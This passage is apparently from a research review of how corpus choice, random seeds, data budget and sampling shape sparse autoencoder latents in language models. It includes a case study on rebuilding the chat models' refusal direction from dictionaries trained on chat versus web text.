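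Gupte and colleagues give the general form of this argument. If the columns of $W$ are perpendicular directions of length one and $Q$ is a rotation, then $W' = WQ$ gives

$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top},$$

so the reconstruction doesn't change. The latents do, from $z$ to $Q^{\top}z$. A linear probe on all the latents works equally well in either dictionary, because it can rotate its weights to compensate, but a probe on one latent may fail after the rotation.

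Real SAEs have non-negative latents and are trained to be sparse, which rules out most rotations. But which dictionary is sparser depends on the data. If the four axes are concepts that usually appear separately, A uses fewer latents. If they usually appear together in equal amounts, as in $(1,1,1,1)$, B uses one latent and A uses four. The corpus can therefore change the latents an SAE learns even when the model and the directions it uses stay the same.

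Gupte and colleagues found this gap between reconstruction and latents in Pythia-160M. They trained the model for five rounds on text written by its own previous version, then fine-tuned the original dictionary on the changed activations. Reconstruction largely recovered, and probes on all latents recovered too, but probes on the top few latents still performed worse than in a control model trained on real text. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects varied by layer and measure.

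### How much two random seeds differ

Dictionaries trained on the same corpus also differ from each other, and any difference between dictionaries trained on different corpora includes this variation. Paulo and Belrose measured part of it by training two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order, and differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. By the strict encoder-and-decoder test, they shared 42% of their latents. With seven more seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary matched nothing in any of the other eight. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared 30% of their latents.

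Some unmatched latents are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then scored how well the explanation predicted where the latent fired. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest counterpart in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer, often foreign, words. A reader could easily have attributed the legal latent to the training text if the two dictionaries had been trained on different corpora.

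Latents that fired often were generally more likely to appear in every seed, and the rarest were more likely to appear in only one, although there were many exceptions. Agreement between seeds fell as the dictionaries got wider or allowed more active latents, and rose with longer training.

Gerasimov and colleagues studied what the seed-dependent latents do. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the initialisation. Each had 16,384 latents and was trained on a billion tokens of FineWeb. For each latent in one dictionary, they estimated its reappearance probability as the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if this probability was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable, and the average probability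 was about 75%.

That average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the experiments differ in the model, the location in the model, the width and the matching rule. The baseline also changes with the type of dictionary, as these figures from Gerasimov and colleagues for GPT-2 show:

| Dictionary type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with $L_1$ penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
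| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

A researcher therefore can't take a baseline from a published study unless the set-up is the same. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training tokens from 10 million to 10 billion, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

The unstable latents mattered little for reconstruction. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but explained variance and next-token loss still worsened much less than when they removed the stable latents. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. 39% of their automatically written explanations mentioned a "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

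The unstable latents of different seeds occupied similar regions of the activation space, even though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents of other dictionaries nearly as well as those dictionaries' own main directions did. They then built an artificial dataset with 80 concepts in general directions and 20 crowded into a two-dimensional plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80 concepts individually. For the other 20, the dictionaries recovered the plane but divided it differently each time, much as in the rotation example above, and individual directions reappeared only about 25% of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this shows how instability can arise, not that every unstable latent in a language model arises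 this way.

Their finding is less reassuring for rare concepts. As the previous section showed, a latent for a very rare concept barely affects explained variance or next-token loss, even when it is useful to someone looking for that concept. Rare latents are also the most likely to change with the seed, and researchers usually choose a new corpus to get them, so it is easy to confuse the effect of changing the corpus with the effect of changing the seed.

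### What changes with the amount of data

Different training budgets also produce different latents, as the first section showed for one dictionary on Gemma-2-2B. The full study by Ghosh and colleagues covers three models (Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B) and four designs (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka). They trained dictionaries on 1%, 5% or 10% of a stream of 500 million activations from FineWeb and compared them with dictionaries trained on the whole stream.

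Reconstruction quality leveled off early. A BatchTopK dictionary of 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with 80 active per token, recovered 97.9% of the cross-entropy loss after training on 5 million activations and 98.7% after 500 million. The difference looks small partly because the score uses a generous baseline. The smaller run left 2.1% of the loss unrecovered, about 60% more than the 1.3% left by the larger run. Scores for probing, automated explanations and interventions didn't improve consistently with more data.

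The latents kept changing. The table shows the percentage of latents that passed the strict test from Paulo and Belrose, with the 500-million dictionary as the reference. It also shows the percentage for which the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same counterpart, regardless of similarity.

| Model and design | Same counterpart, 5M | Same counterpart, 50M | Strict match, 5M | Strict match, 25M | Strict match, 50M |
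|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 76% | 85% | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 67% | 83% | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 70% | 82% | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 66% | 85% | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 74% | 80% | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 47% | 69% | 2% | 8% | 15% |

For the Gemma BatchTopK dictionary, the paired decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.45 at 5 million, so most latents already had a recognisable partner but pointed in a noticeably different direction from it.

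Two details of the experiment make these percentages hard to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues print three examples of matched latents, and two of the three have the same index in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 latents, this would be very unlikely unless the dictionaries started from the same weights, which would probably raise the match rates above what independent seeds would give. One of those two pairs also has an average similarity below 0.2.

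Training length may also have varied with the budget. Ghosh and colleagues say that they used the same number of optimisation steps at every budget, but also that they used each selected activation only once. With their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations would last for about 2,400 updates and 500 million for about 244,000. If the number of updates did vary, part of the rise in matching came from longer training rather than more varied data.

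Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when the two dictionaries should agree. Suppose one is trained on $N$ activations and the other on a fixed random fraction $q$ of them. As $N$ grows, the distance between the two sets of decoder directions,

$$\min_{P}\left\|\bar{D}_{q,N} - \bar{D}_{1,N}P\right\|_F ,$$

goes to zero in probability, and so does the same distance for the encoders. Here $\bar{D}$ holds the directions scaled to length one, and $P$ reorders the latents of the full-data dictionary. The theorem needs four assumptions:

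- Both runs minimise the same objective over the same underlying distribution of activations.
- With enough data, the average loss on each sample approaches the average over that distribution, for all dictionaries at once.
- Training gets close to the best possible dictionary for its sample.
- All the best dictionaries for the distribution contain the same latents, apart from their order.

The last two assumptions are doubtful in practice. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the loss, which keep training from reaching the best dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found low-dimensional regions, which suggest that several equally good dictionaries may exist. Changing the corpus also breaks the first assumption, because the two runs then have different target distributions, and more data can't be expected to make their latents converge.

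### Changing the composition at a fixed size

Ghosh and colleagues also varied which activations they kept, but not how many. Random sampling preserves the mix of the original stream. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen, so it favours unusual activations. At 5 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, the activations it chose were on average 29% longer than those in the stream.

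In the BatchTopK example above, farthest-point sampling lowered loss recovered at 5 million activations from 97.9% to 95.1%. But across all the matched comparisons, it gave better automated explanation scores 79% of the time. Training on unusual activations may have produced latents that are easier to describe, but the sampling also changed the sparsity. On the evaluation text, the dictionary trained on farthest-point samples had an L0 of 51, compared with 80 for the one trained on random samples. Sparser dictionaries in this study tended to get better explanation scores even when the sampling method was the same. Among the 16,384-latent ReLU dictionaries trained on the full stream, the score rose from 0.71 at an L0 of about 1,290 to 0.85 at an L0 of 84. So at least part of the difference in explanation scores between the sampling methods may come from L0.

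### Studies that changed the corpus

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 both changed the training corpus and measured the variation between seeds. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg come closest to a direct measurement. They trained dictionaries on five text distributions, using two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Pairs of corpora shared between 26% and 59% of latents. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was mostly 0% and at most 15%.

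They explain the overlap with a theorem they call the recovery principle. If a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, a dictionary of limited width with suitable sparsity recovers the most common ones in its training data. Dictionaries trained on different corpora should therefore share the features that are common in both. This is similar to the frequency argument in the previous section, but it also explains why training doesn't merge features into combinations. Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a pavement most days and could invent a single word for the pair. On a day with a tree and no pavement, that word would need a correction, so separate words give shorter descriptions overall. If two features always occur together in the corpus, the argument fails and no dictionary trained on that corpus can separate them.

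We can't tell from the 26% to 59% range how much of the remaining difference comes from the corpora. Paulo and Belrose found that changing only the seed can leave more than half of the latents unmatched, though they studied language models, not embedding models. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's results are a rough guide to variation on a single corpus. About 70% of the latents in their dictionary of about 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary trained on the same data. Other comparisons have no baseline, including the refusal study in the next section, which used a single run per corpus.

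### Designing a corpus experiment

A sound experiment uses the same model, layer, width, dictionary design, number of activations, number of updates and rules for dropping token positions for both corpora. It trains several dictionaries on each corpus, each with its own initial weights and its own sample of documents. Paulo and Belrose kept the data and its order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so their baselines omit the variation from sampling different documents from the same corpus. The baseline should include this variation because dictionaries from different corpora are always trained on different documents.

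With four dictionaries trained on web text and four on chat data, there are 12 pairs within a corpus and 16 pairs across corpora. If pairs within a corpus share 55% of their latents on average and pairs across corpora share 40%, the difference in corpus accounts for 15 percentage points of the 60% mismatch across corpora. The other 45 points would have occurred even with the same corpus.

Each dictionary appears in seven of the 28 pairs, so a test that treats the pairs as independent would be overconfident. A permutation test avoids this. Eight dictionaries can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, so the probability that the division by corpus produces the largest gap by chance is 1 in 35, or about 3%. With three dictionaries per corpus there are only 10 divisions, so this probability can't be lower than 10%.

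Dictionaries must be trained on enough activations that those from the same corpus share many of their latents. If they share only 2%, as in the strict match for Gemma BatchTopK at 5 million activations, changing the corpus can barely lower that figure.

All the dictionaries should then run on the same evaluation text, which should include held-out documents from both corpora. Researchers should match the L0 measured on this text, not the training setting. In the farthest-point experiment, the BatchTopK dictionaries had the same target of 80 active latents but ended up with very different L0 values. One way to match L0 is to train dictionaries on each corpus at several sparsity levels and compare those with similar measured values. L0 can also differ between the two halves of the evaluation text, so it is worth reporting for each half.

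Researchers can adapt the reappearance probability of Gerasimov and colleagues to find the latents that a corpus added. For each latent in a chat dictionary, they would count how many of the other chat dictionaries and how many of the web dictionaries contain a match. A latent found in all three other chat dictionaries and none of the four web dictionaries is probably due to the chat data. One found in no other dictionary could be due to the random seed. Because rare latents vary most, researchers should compare each latent with others of similar activation frequency.

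A single dictionary also contains only some of the latents that a corpus can produce. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee combined dictionaries trained from different initial weights and reported better reconstruction and stability than from one larger dictionary with the same total number of latents. Pooling the web dictionaries in this way makes the comparison stricter, because a chat latent then counts as new only if no web run produced it.

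If the experiment concerns one concept, researchers can record whether each dictionary has a latent for it. They choose the best latent on one set of labelled examples and test it on another. If all four chat dictionaries have a latent for the concept and none of the four web dictionaries do, the probability of that exact split by chance is 1 in 70. This test doesn't require matching latents between dictionaries, and it works even if the latents point in somewhat different directions in each run.

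## Chat transcripts compared with web text

Much safety research studies behaviours of chat models, such as refusing a harmful request, that are scarce in web text. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, ran an early controlled comparison of chat transcripts and web text as training data. They trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their corpus and tested how well each represented a direction that earlier work had linked to refusal.

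### One chat model, two corpora

Kissane and colleagues trained two sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 13 of 24 in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, an Alibaba assistant model with about half a billion parameters. They trained one on a version of the Pile without copyrighted material and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, using 400 million tokens for each. Both had the original ReLU design, 32,768 latents and the same hyperparameters.

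A chat model expects control tokens that mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends, so both corpora were put into the model's chat format. Each Pile document became a user's message, followed by the marker that opens the assistant's reply, with no reply after it. The LMSYS conversations kept both the instruction and the reply. Both dictionaries were therefore trained on control tokens, but in the Pile version the marker that opens a reply nearly always followed an ordinary document and rarely a harmful request.

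They then evaluated each dictionary on both kinds of text. The loss increase is $H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$ in the notation of the first section.

| Evaluated on | Trained on | Explained variance | Loss increase | Loss recovered | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 81.2% | 0.390 | 96.2% | 57 |
| LMSYS | Pile | 75.4% | 0.502 | 95.1% | 75 |
| Pile | LMSYS | 74.2% | 0.616 | 93.7% | 71 |
| Pile | Pile | 80.8% | 0.280 | 97.1% | 63 |

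Each dictionary did better on its own kind of text. On chat data, the Pile dictionary left 30% more variance unexplained than the chat dictionary did, even though it used 18 more latents per token, so the gap would probably be larger at equal L0. The differences in loss were less symmetrical than those in unexplained variance. The Pile dictionary raised the loss on chat data by 29% more than the chat dictionary did, but on Pile text the chat dictionary raised it 2.2 times as much as the Pile dictionary did. These ratios are rough because the evaluation covered only 20 sequences of 2,048 tokens for each kind of text.

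### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Reconstruction scores are weak evidence about single latents, but for refusal there was something more specific to check against. Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Kissane and colleagues estimated this direction for Qwen from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They took the activation at the last token before the reply and subtracted the two averages:

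$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harm}} - \bar{x}_{\text{safe}} .$$

An SAE's encoder is trained on whole activations, not on differences between them, so they did not pass $r$ itself through the dictionary. They reconstructed each activation separately and subtracted the averages of the reconstructions. The decoder bias cancels, which leaves

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i m_i\, d_i , \qquad m_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harm}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{safe}} .$$

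A latent with an average activation of 4 on harmful instructions and 1 on harmless ones contributes $3d_i$. A latent with the same average activation on both contributes nothing, however high that average is.

The chat dictionary's $\hat{r}$ was much closer to $r$ than the Pile dictionary's, both in cosine similarity and in relative error, $\|r - \hat{r}\|^2 / \|r\|^2$. But a good $\hat{r}$ could still be a sum of hundreds of small contributions, which would tell a person little. They therefore ranked the latents by the size of $m_i$, kept the top $k$, and fitted new coefficients $c_i$ by linear regression to minimise

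$$\frac{\left\| r - \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} c_i\, d_i \right\|^2}{\|r\|^2} .$$

The Pile dictionary needed more than 32 latents to get a lower error than the chat dictionary got with one. The exact number depends on how the latents are chosen, since those with the largest $m_i$ may have overlapping directions. A better search might need fewer Pile latents, but it could also improve the chat dictionary's result.

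The top latents also differ in kind. Kissane and colleagues interpreted each one by reading the examples that activated it most, drawn from about 4 million tokens of LMSYS text. They describe these interpretations as shallow and possibly wrong.

| Dictionary | $m_i$ | Where the latent is most active |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.55 | control tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
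| Chat | 0.92 | the same position, often after requests with sexual content |
| Chat | −0.79 | control tokens at the end of harmless instructions |
| Pile | 1.18 | control tokens, often at the end of an assistant's reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | newlines and some control tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | −0.84 | control tokens at the end of harmless instructions |

The first Pile latent is odd because the wrapped Pile documents contained no finished replies. Qwen's format ends user and assistant turns with the same marker, so the latent may have learned to fire on the marker after web documents and then fired on it after replies too.

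The Pile latent closest in direction to $r$ seems to be a general one for mentions of harm. It often fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" inside a request, not at the end where the model is about to refuse. The frequency argument predicts this, because text about violence is common in the Pile and harmful instructions to an assistant are rare. A dictionary with 32,768 latents therefore has a broad latent for violence but none for harmful instructions. The rest of the refusal direction is spread over dozens of other latents.

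Intervening on the model along the chat dictionary's most refusal-aligned latent had a larger effect on whether the model refused than intervening along the web-text dictionary's.

### The text matters more than the model

Both dictionaries compared so far were trained on the same chat model. Kissane and colleagues also trained two on the Qwen1.5 0.5B base model, which has had no chat training, using the same tokens, chat format and hyperparameters. They then tested how well these dictionaries rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction. The base-model dictionary trained on LMSYS rebuilt it better than the chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile, and one of its latents was closer to the refusal direction than any latent in the other dictionary.

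This suggests that the base model's activations already vary along much of the refusal direction when the text contains harmful requests to an assistant, even though a base model doesn't reliably refuse anything. Alternatively, Qwen's base model may be a poor example of a model without chat training. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that base-model dictionaries lost hardly any accuracy on the chat versions of the later Qwen2.5 models, and attributes this to a large amount of conversation data in the base models' pretraining. If the same is true of Qwen1.5, the refusal result may not carry over to models pretrained on less dialogue.

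A dictionary trained only on the LMSYS instructions, about 100 million tokens, also rebuilt the refusal direction better than the Pile dictionary, so the replies in the chat corpus were not essential. That makes sense, since the direction comes from the end of an instruction, before any reply. LMSYS replies come from many different chatbots, and Kissane and colleagues thought that replies written by the model being studied might matter for other concepts.

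The study has obvious limits, most of which are listed in the paper. It used one very small model and one dictionary design, and trained only one dictionary for each combination of model and corpus. Having only one run per combination is the most worrying limit, given Paulo and Belrose's work on random seeds. Three dictionaries trained on chat text beat the chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile, but these are not independent replications because all three are compared with the same Pile dictionary. If that dictionary lacked a good refusal latent because of its initialisation, all three comparisons would be affected. The gap between one latent and more than 32 is large enough that I expect it to hold across more seeds, but this experiment doesn't measure the size of the seed effect.

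It is also unclear whether a wider dictionary trained on web text would learn a clean refusal latent. The project started when one of the researchers noticed that the refusal direction was spread over many latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, so this spread isn't confined to Qwen. Kissane and colleagues suggested repeating the tests on Gemma Scope dictionaries for the 9B model, which have up to a million latents. If one of those has a clean refusal latent, chat data isn't necessary for learning it, but lets a smaller dictionary do so.

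### The feature-drift account

Galichin and colleagues, by contrast, use dictionaries trained on base models to argue that fine-tuning a model into an assistant mostly keeps the same concepts but changes when and how strongly each one is active. They call this feature drift. If they are right, a dictionary trained on the base model already contains the latents needed to describe the chat model.

The study tested six base models and their chat versions, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. It trained a TopK dictionary with 65,536 latents and 100 active per token at an early, a middle and a late layer of each base model, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, an open pretraining corpus. Running the base model on LMSYS chats instead of SlimPajama raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model on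 the same chats added another 2% to 3%. So here too, changing the text increased the error more than changing the model did, with a different dictionary design and several larger models. Dictionaries trained on the chat models with chat data reconstructed activations better than the transferred ones, even though they were trained on only half a billion tokens.

An earlier post by Kissane and colleagues had explained this kind of transfer by the similarity of base and chat activations. Galichin and colleagues object that the activations often differ. They ran both models on identical SlimPajama tokens and kept the ones where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which was 13% to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. On those tokens they computed

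$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}\left(x_{\text{chat}},\, \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\right)}{\text{MSE}\left(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}}\right)}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|} .$$

The first ratio, which compares the reconstruction error with the distance between the two models' activations, was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation was. The second ratio, which compares the sets of latents active in the two models, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents in each model, that means the models shared about 18 to 67.

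This evidence is weaker than it seems. The tokens were selected because the two activations were far apart, which makes the denominator of the first ratio large and a value below 1 easier to reach. The second has no baseline for how much the active set changes between any two activations that far apart. The test also used web text, which contains little to prompt the chat model to behave like an assistant.

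The refusal case study is more direct. It uses Gemma-2-2B at layer 15 and only the base model's dictionary, trained on SlimPajama. Galichin and colleagues computed the chat model's refusal direction as before, then picked the $k$ latents whose activation rose most from harmless to harmful prompts, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They then fitted a combination of the chosen latents' decoder directions to the refusal direction.

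| Latents used | Cosine, chosen on chat model | Cosine, chosen on base model | Relative error, chosen on chat model | Relative error, chosen on base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.912 | 0.987 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.811 | 0.902 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.738 | 0.882 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents appeared in both the chat model's selection and the base model's. Intervening with the direction rebuilt from the chat model's selection changed whether the chat model refused, while the direction rebuilt from the base model's selection had much less effect. The researchers conclude that chat training produced refusal by making existing latents fire on harmful instructions.

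### Where the accounts conflict

Part of the disagreement disappears because one claim is about the model and the other is about the dictionary. The feature drift claim is that chat training adds few new directions to the model, and the dataset claim is that training a dictionary on web text doesn't produce a latent for refusal. Both can be true, and the base-model dictionary trained on LMSYS supports both. Its latents came from a model that had never been tuned to refuse, but they captured the refusal direction better than latents from the chat model run on web text.

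The studies conflict over whether a dictionary trained on web text is good enough for studying a chat model. Galichin and colleagues suggest monitoring how existing latents drift instead of searching for new ones, but their own table gives reason to doubt this. With 64 latents from the web-trained dictionary, 74% of the squared length of the refusal direction is still missing, and the best single latent has a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it. This is the pattern that Kissane and colleagues found with the Pile dictionary, a concept scattered over many latents, in a different model and with a dictionary twice as wide.

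An analysis that uses only a dictionary trained on the base model can't discover new latents, because it describes every activation in terms of the latents the dictionary already has. Anything that chat training added would appear as reconstruction error. The successful intervention doesn't rule out such additions. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the refusal direction contains a good deal of that direction, and intervening along it could work for that reason alone, whatever the 64 latents mean.

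Two details of the method also make the table hard to compare with the Qwen results:

- The fit allowed only positive coefficients on latents that are more active on harmful prompts. In the Qwen experiment, the third most important latent in both dictionaries had a negative coefficient and marked the end of harmless instructions. Leaving out such latents makes the drift reconstruction look worse than it needs to.
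- The chat model's prompts used its chat template, while the base model's prompts used plain text ending in a newline. The two selections may share only 5 latents partly because the activations came from different tokens.

An experiment on one model could distinguish between three hypotheses that predict different results. It would train dictionaries on each combination of model (base or chat) and text (web or chat), with all text in the same chat format, several seeds per combination and equal L0. It would then measure how few latents each dictionary needs to reconstruct the refusal direction.

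| Dictionary | Refusal reuses concepts that web text already covers | Base model has the concepts, but web text rarely activates them | Chat training adds a new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, web text | few latents | many | many |
| Base model, chat text | few | few | many |
| Chat model, web text | few | many | many |
| Chat model, chat text | few | few | few |

The Qwen results fit the middle hypothesis best. They don't rule out some contribution from the last one, because the most direct test compared the base model using chat text with the chat model using web text. The relevant comparison for new directions is how close the base model comes to the chat model when both use chat text.

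When Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, they generated 1,024 replies from the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B and reconstructed the activations with dictionaries trained on the base model and others trained on the chat model. The base dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than the chat ones, but left more variance unexplained. They speculate that chat training mostly reweights old concepts and also adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token, so missing those would hurt the reconstruction more than the loss. They trained the chat-model dictionaries on the same pretraining documents as the main suite, wrapped in the chat format, rather than on conversations. They left out the user prefix because its tokens have unusually long activation vectors. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the model, and can't show what chat text would have added.

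### What public dictionaries are trained on

Thomas McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that sparse autoencoders for Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the most effective features for chat applications when trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, and that using a non-chat dataset or a non-chat model worked less well. Kissane and colleagues cite this as consistent with their own result. No published comparison supports McGrath's report, but it covers a much larger model than Qwen1.5 0.5B.

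Google changed its method between releases. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, took user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and from OASST1, an open collection of conversations written by volunteers, and had the matching Gemma model write the replies. They initialised each chat dictionary from the base model's dictionary and fine-tuned it on these conversations, because earlier transfer results suggested few latents would need replacing. Each latent keeps its index, so a chat dictionary can also be compared directly with its base counterpart. Google DeepMind (2025) released the suite in December 2025.

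In *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained dictionaries for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models on in-house pretraining data, and only one of the seven is a chat model. A separate group objected to the reliance on base models. Its paper, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), covers the chat-tuned Qwen3 models because they better represent what people deploy, but its training text is FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. It therefore switches from base to chat models but not from web to chat text, and the change of text mattered more in the refusal experiment. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained its dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B on SlimPajama.

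| Suite | Model | Training text | Chat, code and web shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, main suite | Gemma 2 base | same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text | proprietary, no shares given |
| Gemma Scope, chat-model dictionaries | Gemma 2 9B chat | the same kind of documents, in chat format | proprietary, no shares given |
| Gemma Scope 2, base | Gemma 3 base, 270M to 27B | same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text | proprietary, no shares given |
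| Gemma Scope 2, chat | Gemma 3 chat | Gemma's replies to OASST1 and LMSYS prompts | all chat in the fine-tuning stage, no split between the two sources |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama | open corpus that mixes web pages with code, books and papers |
| Qwen-Scope | six base models and one chat model | in-house pretraining data | proprietary, no shares given |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Qwen3 chat, 1.7B, 4B and 8B | FineWeb-Edu | all web |
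| Goodfire | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LMSYS-Chat-1M | all chat |

When a dictionary's share of chat data is unreported, failing to find a latent is weak evidence about the model. Someone who can't find a refusal latent in Qwen-Scope, for example, doesn't know whether conversations made up 10% of the training text or none of it. The dictionaries also differ in which token positions they were trained on. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope leave out the same special tokens as Gemma Scope, while Qwen-Scope filters out activations whose norms exceed an unspecified threshold.

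A language's share of the training text may also affect how well a dictionary handles it. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much Gemma Scope dictionaries raised the loss on different parts of the Pile. The increase was smallest on formulaic mathematics exercises and largest on Europarl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect this is because Gemma 1's pretraining text was mostly English.

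### Code, and how much of each text to mix

Experiments that raise the share of chat or code in steps and record which latents appear would make it easier to choose a mixture. The closest studies replace the whole corpus instead. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained separate dictionaries on web text, mathematical text and Python code, all for layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B. Each dictionary used BatchTopK, with about 32,000 latents, 32 active per token and 640 million training activations. The researchers varied how many of these activations were distinct and repeated them to reach that total.

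| Text | Best explained variance | Distinct activations needed to come within 0.005 of it |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web) | 0.680 | 40 million |
| FineMath (mathematics) | 0.667 | 80 million |
| Stack-Edu (Python) | 0.716 | 40 million |

Code needed no more distinct data than web text did. The higher explained variance for Python doesn't show that the dictionary represents code better, because each score comes from held-out text of the kind the dictionary was trained on, and such scores aren't comparable between corpora. The experiment also didn't test the Python dictionary on web text or the web-text dictionary on Python, so it has no equivalent of the off-diagonal rows in the Qwen table.

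The result is encouraging for chat data, which is much scarcer than web text. If 40 to 80 million distinct activations are enough for a dictionary of this width, the 100 million tokens of LMSYS instructions are already enough for reconstruction, though they may not be enough for rare concepts. Koriagin and colleagues point out that a concept with frequency $p$ is absent from $U$ independent activations with probability $(1-p)^U$, and that repeating the activations can't introduce it. A concept that occurs once per 100 million tokens has about a 67% chance of being absent from 40 million distinct activations. Ghosh and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since latents kept changing with more data long after reconstruction had levelled off.

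Peng, Kleinberg and Garg instead vary which datasets they include. Their full corpus for an embedding model combines 13 datasets, and some of their smaller mixtures contain six of these each, including a pair with and without Wikipedia. They include each dataset whole, so its proportion of a mixture depends on its size rather than on a choice they made. This tests whether dictionaries trained on different mixtures have latents in common, but not how a dataset's proportion affects the dictionaries.

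Until someone varies the share of chat data directly, the frequency rule gives a rough guide. Suppose, for illustration, that the end of a harmful request accounts for one token in 10,000 of chat data and one in 100 million of web text. By the relation that Templeton and colleagues measured in Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept needs a frequency of about 3 in 100,000 to have an even chance of getting a latent in a dictionary with 32,768 live latents. Pure chat data is well above that threshold. A mixture with a share $q$ of chat data gives a frequency of about $q/10{,}000$, so it needs about 30% chat data to reach the threshold. With a million live latents, 1% chat data is enough.

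The share of chat data a dictionary needs therefore depends on its width, and a data mix that works for a wide dictionary may fail for a narrow one. The rule probably understates the share, because it ignores competition from other chat concepts. It comes from a single model, with dictionaries of a million latents or more, so applying it to a dictionary of 32,768 latents is an extrapolation.

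## Text written by the model itself, including reasoning traces

Many chatbots wrote the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so a dictionary trained on them learns from one model's activations on text that other models generated. Researchers can instead have the model generate the text itself and train the dictionary on its activations during generation. Text is on-policy for a model if that model generated it, and off-policy if a person or another model did.

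### What sampling adds and what it leaves out

When people use an assistant, most of the tokens it processes are usually its own. In off-policy text, which the model wouldn't have written, states that matter in use, such as abandoning an approach halfway through a proof, may be rare or look different. An outside corpus can also contain text that the model represents poorly because the text is too difficult or unlike anything in its pretraining data. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspect that such text makes dictionaries unstable and produces latents that describe the corpus and not the model. Training on text sampled from the model avoids the problem and doesn't require the pretraining data, which many developers keep private.

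The case against follows from the frequency argument. In rollouts, the frequency $p$ of a concept is the rate at which the model writes about it, and a model can recognise things it seldom writes about. An assistant trained to refuse harmful requests writes few instructions for making weapons, for example. The prompts also limit the subjects, and the sampling temperature $T$ limits the variety. If the model gives continuation $i$ a probability $p_i$, sampling picks it with probability

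$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}} .$$

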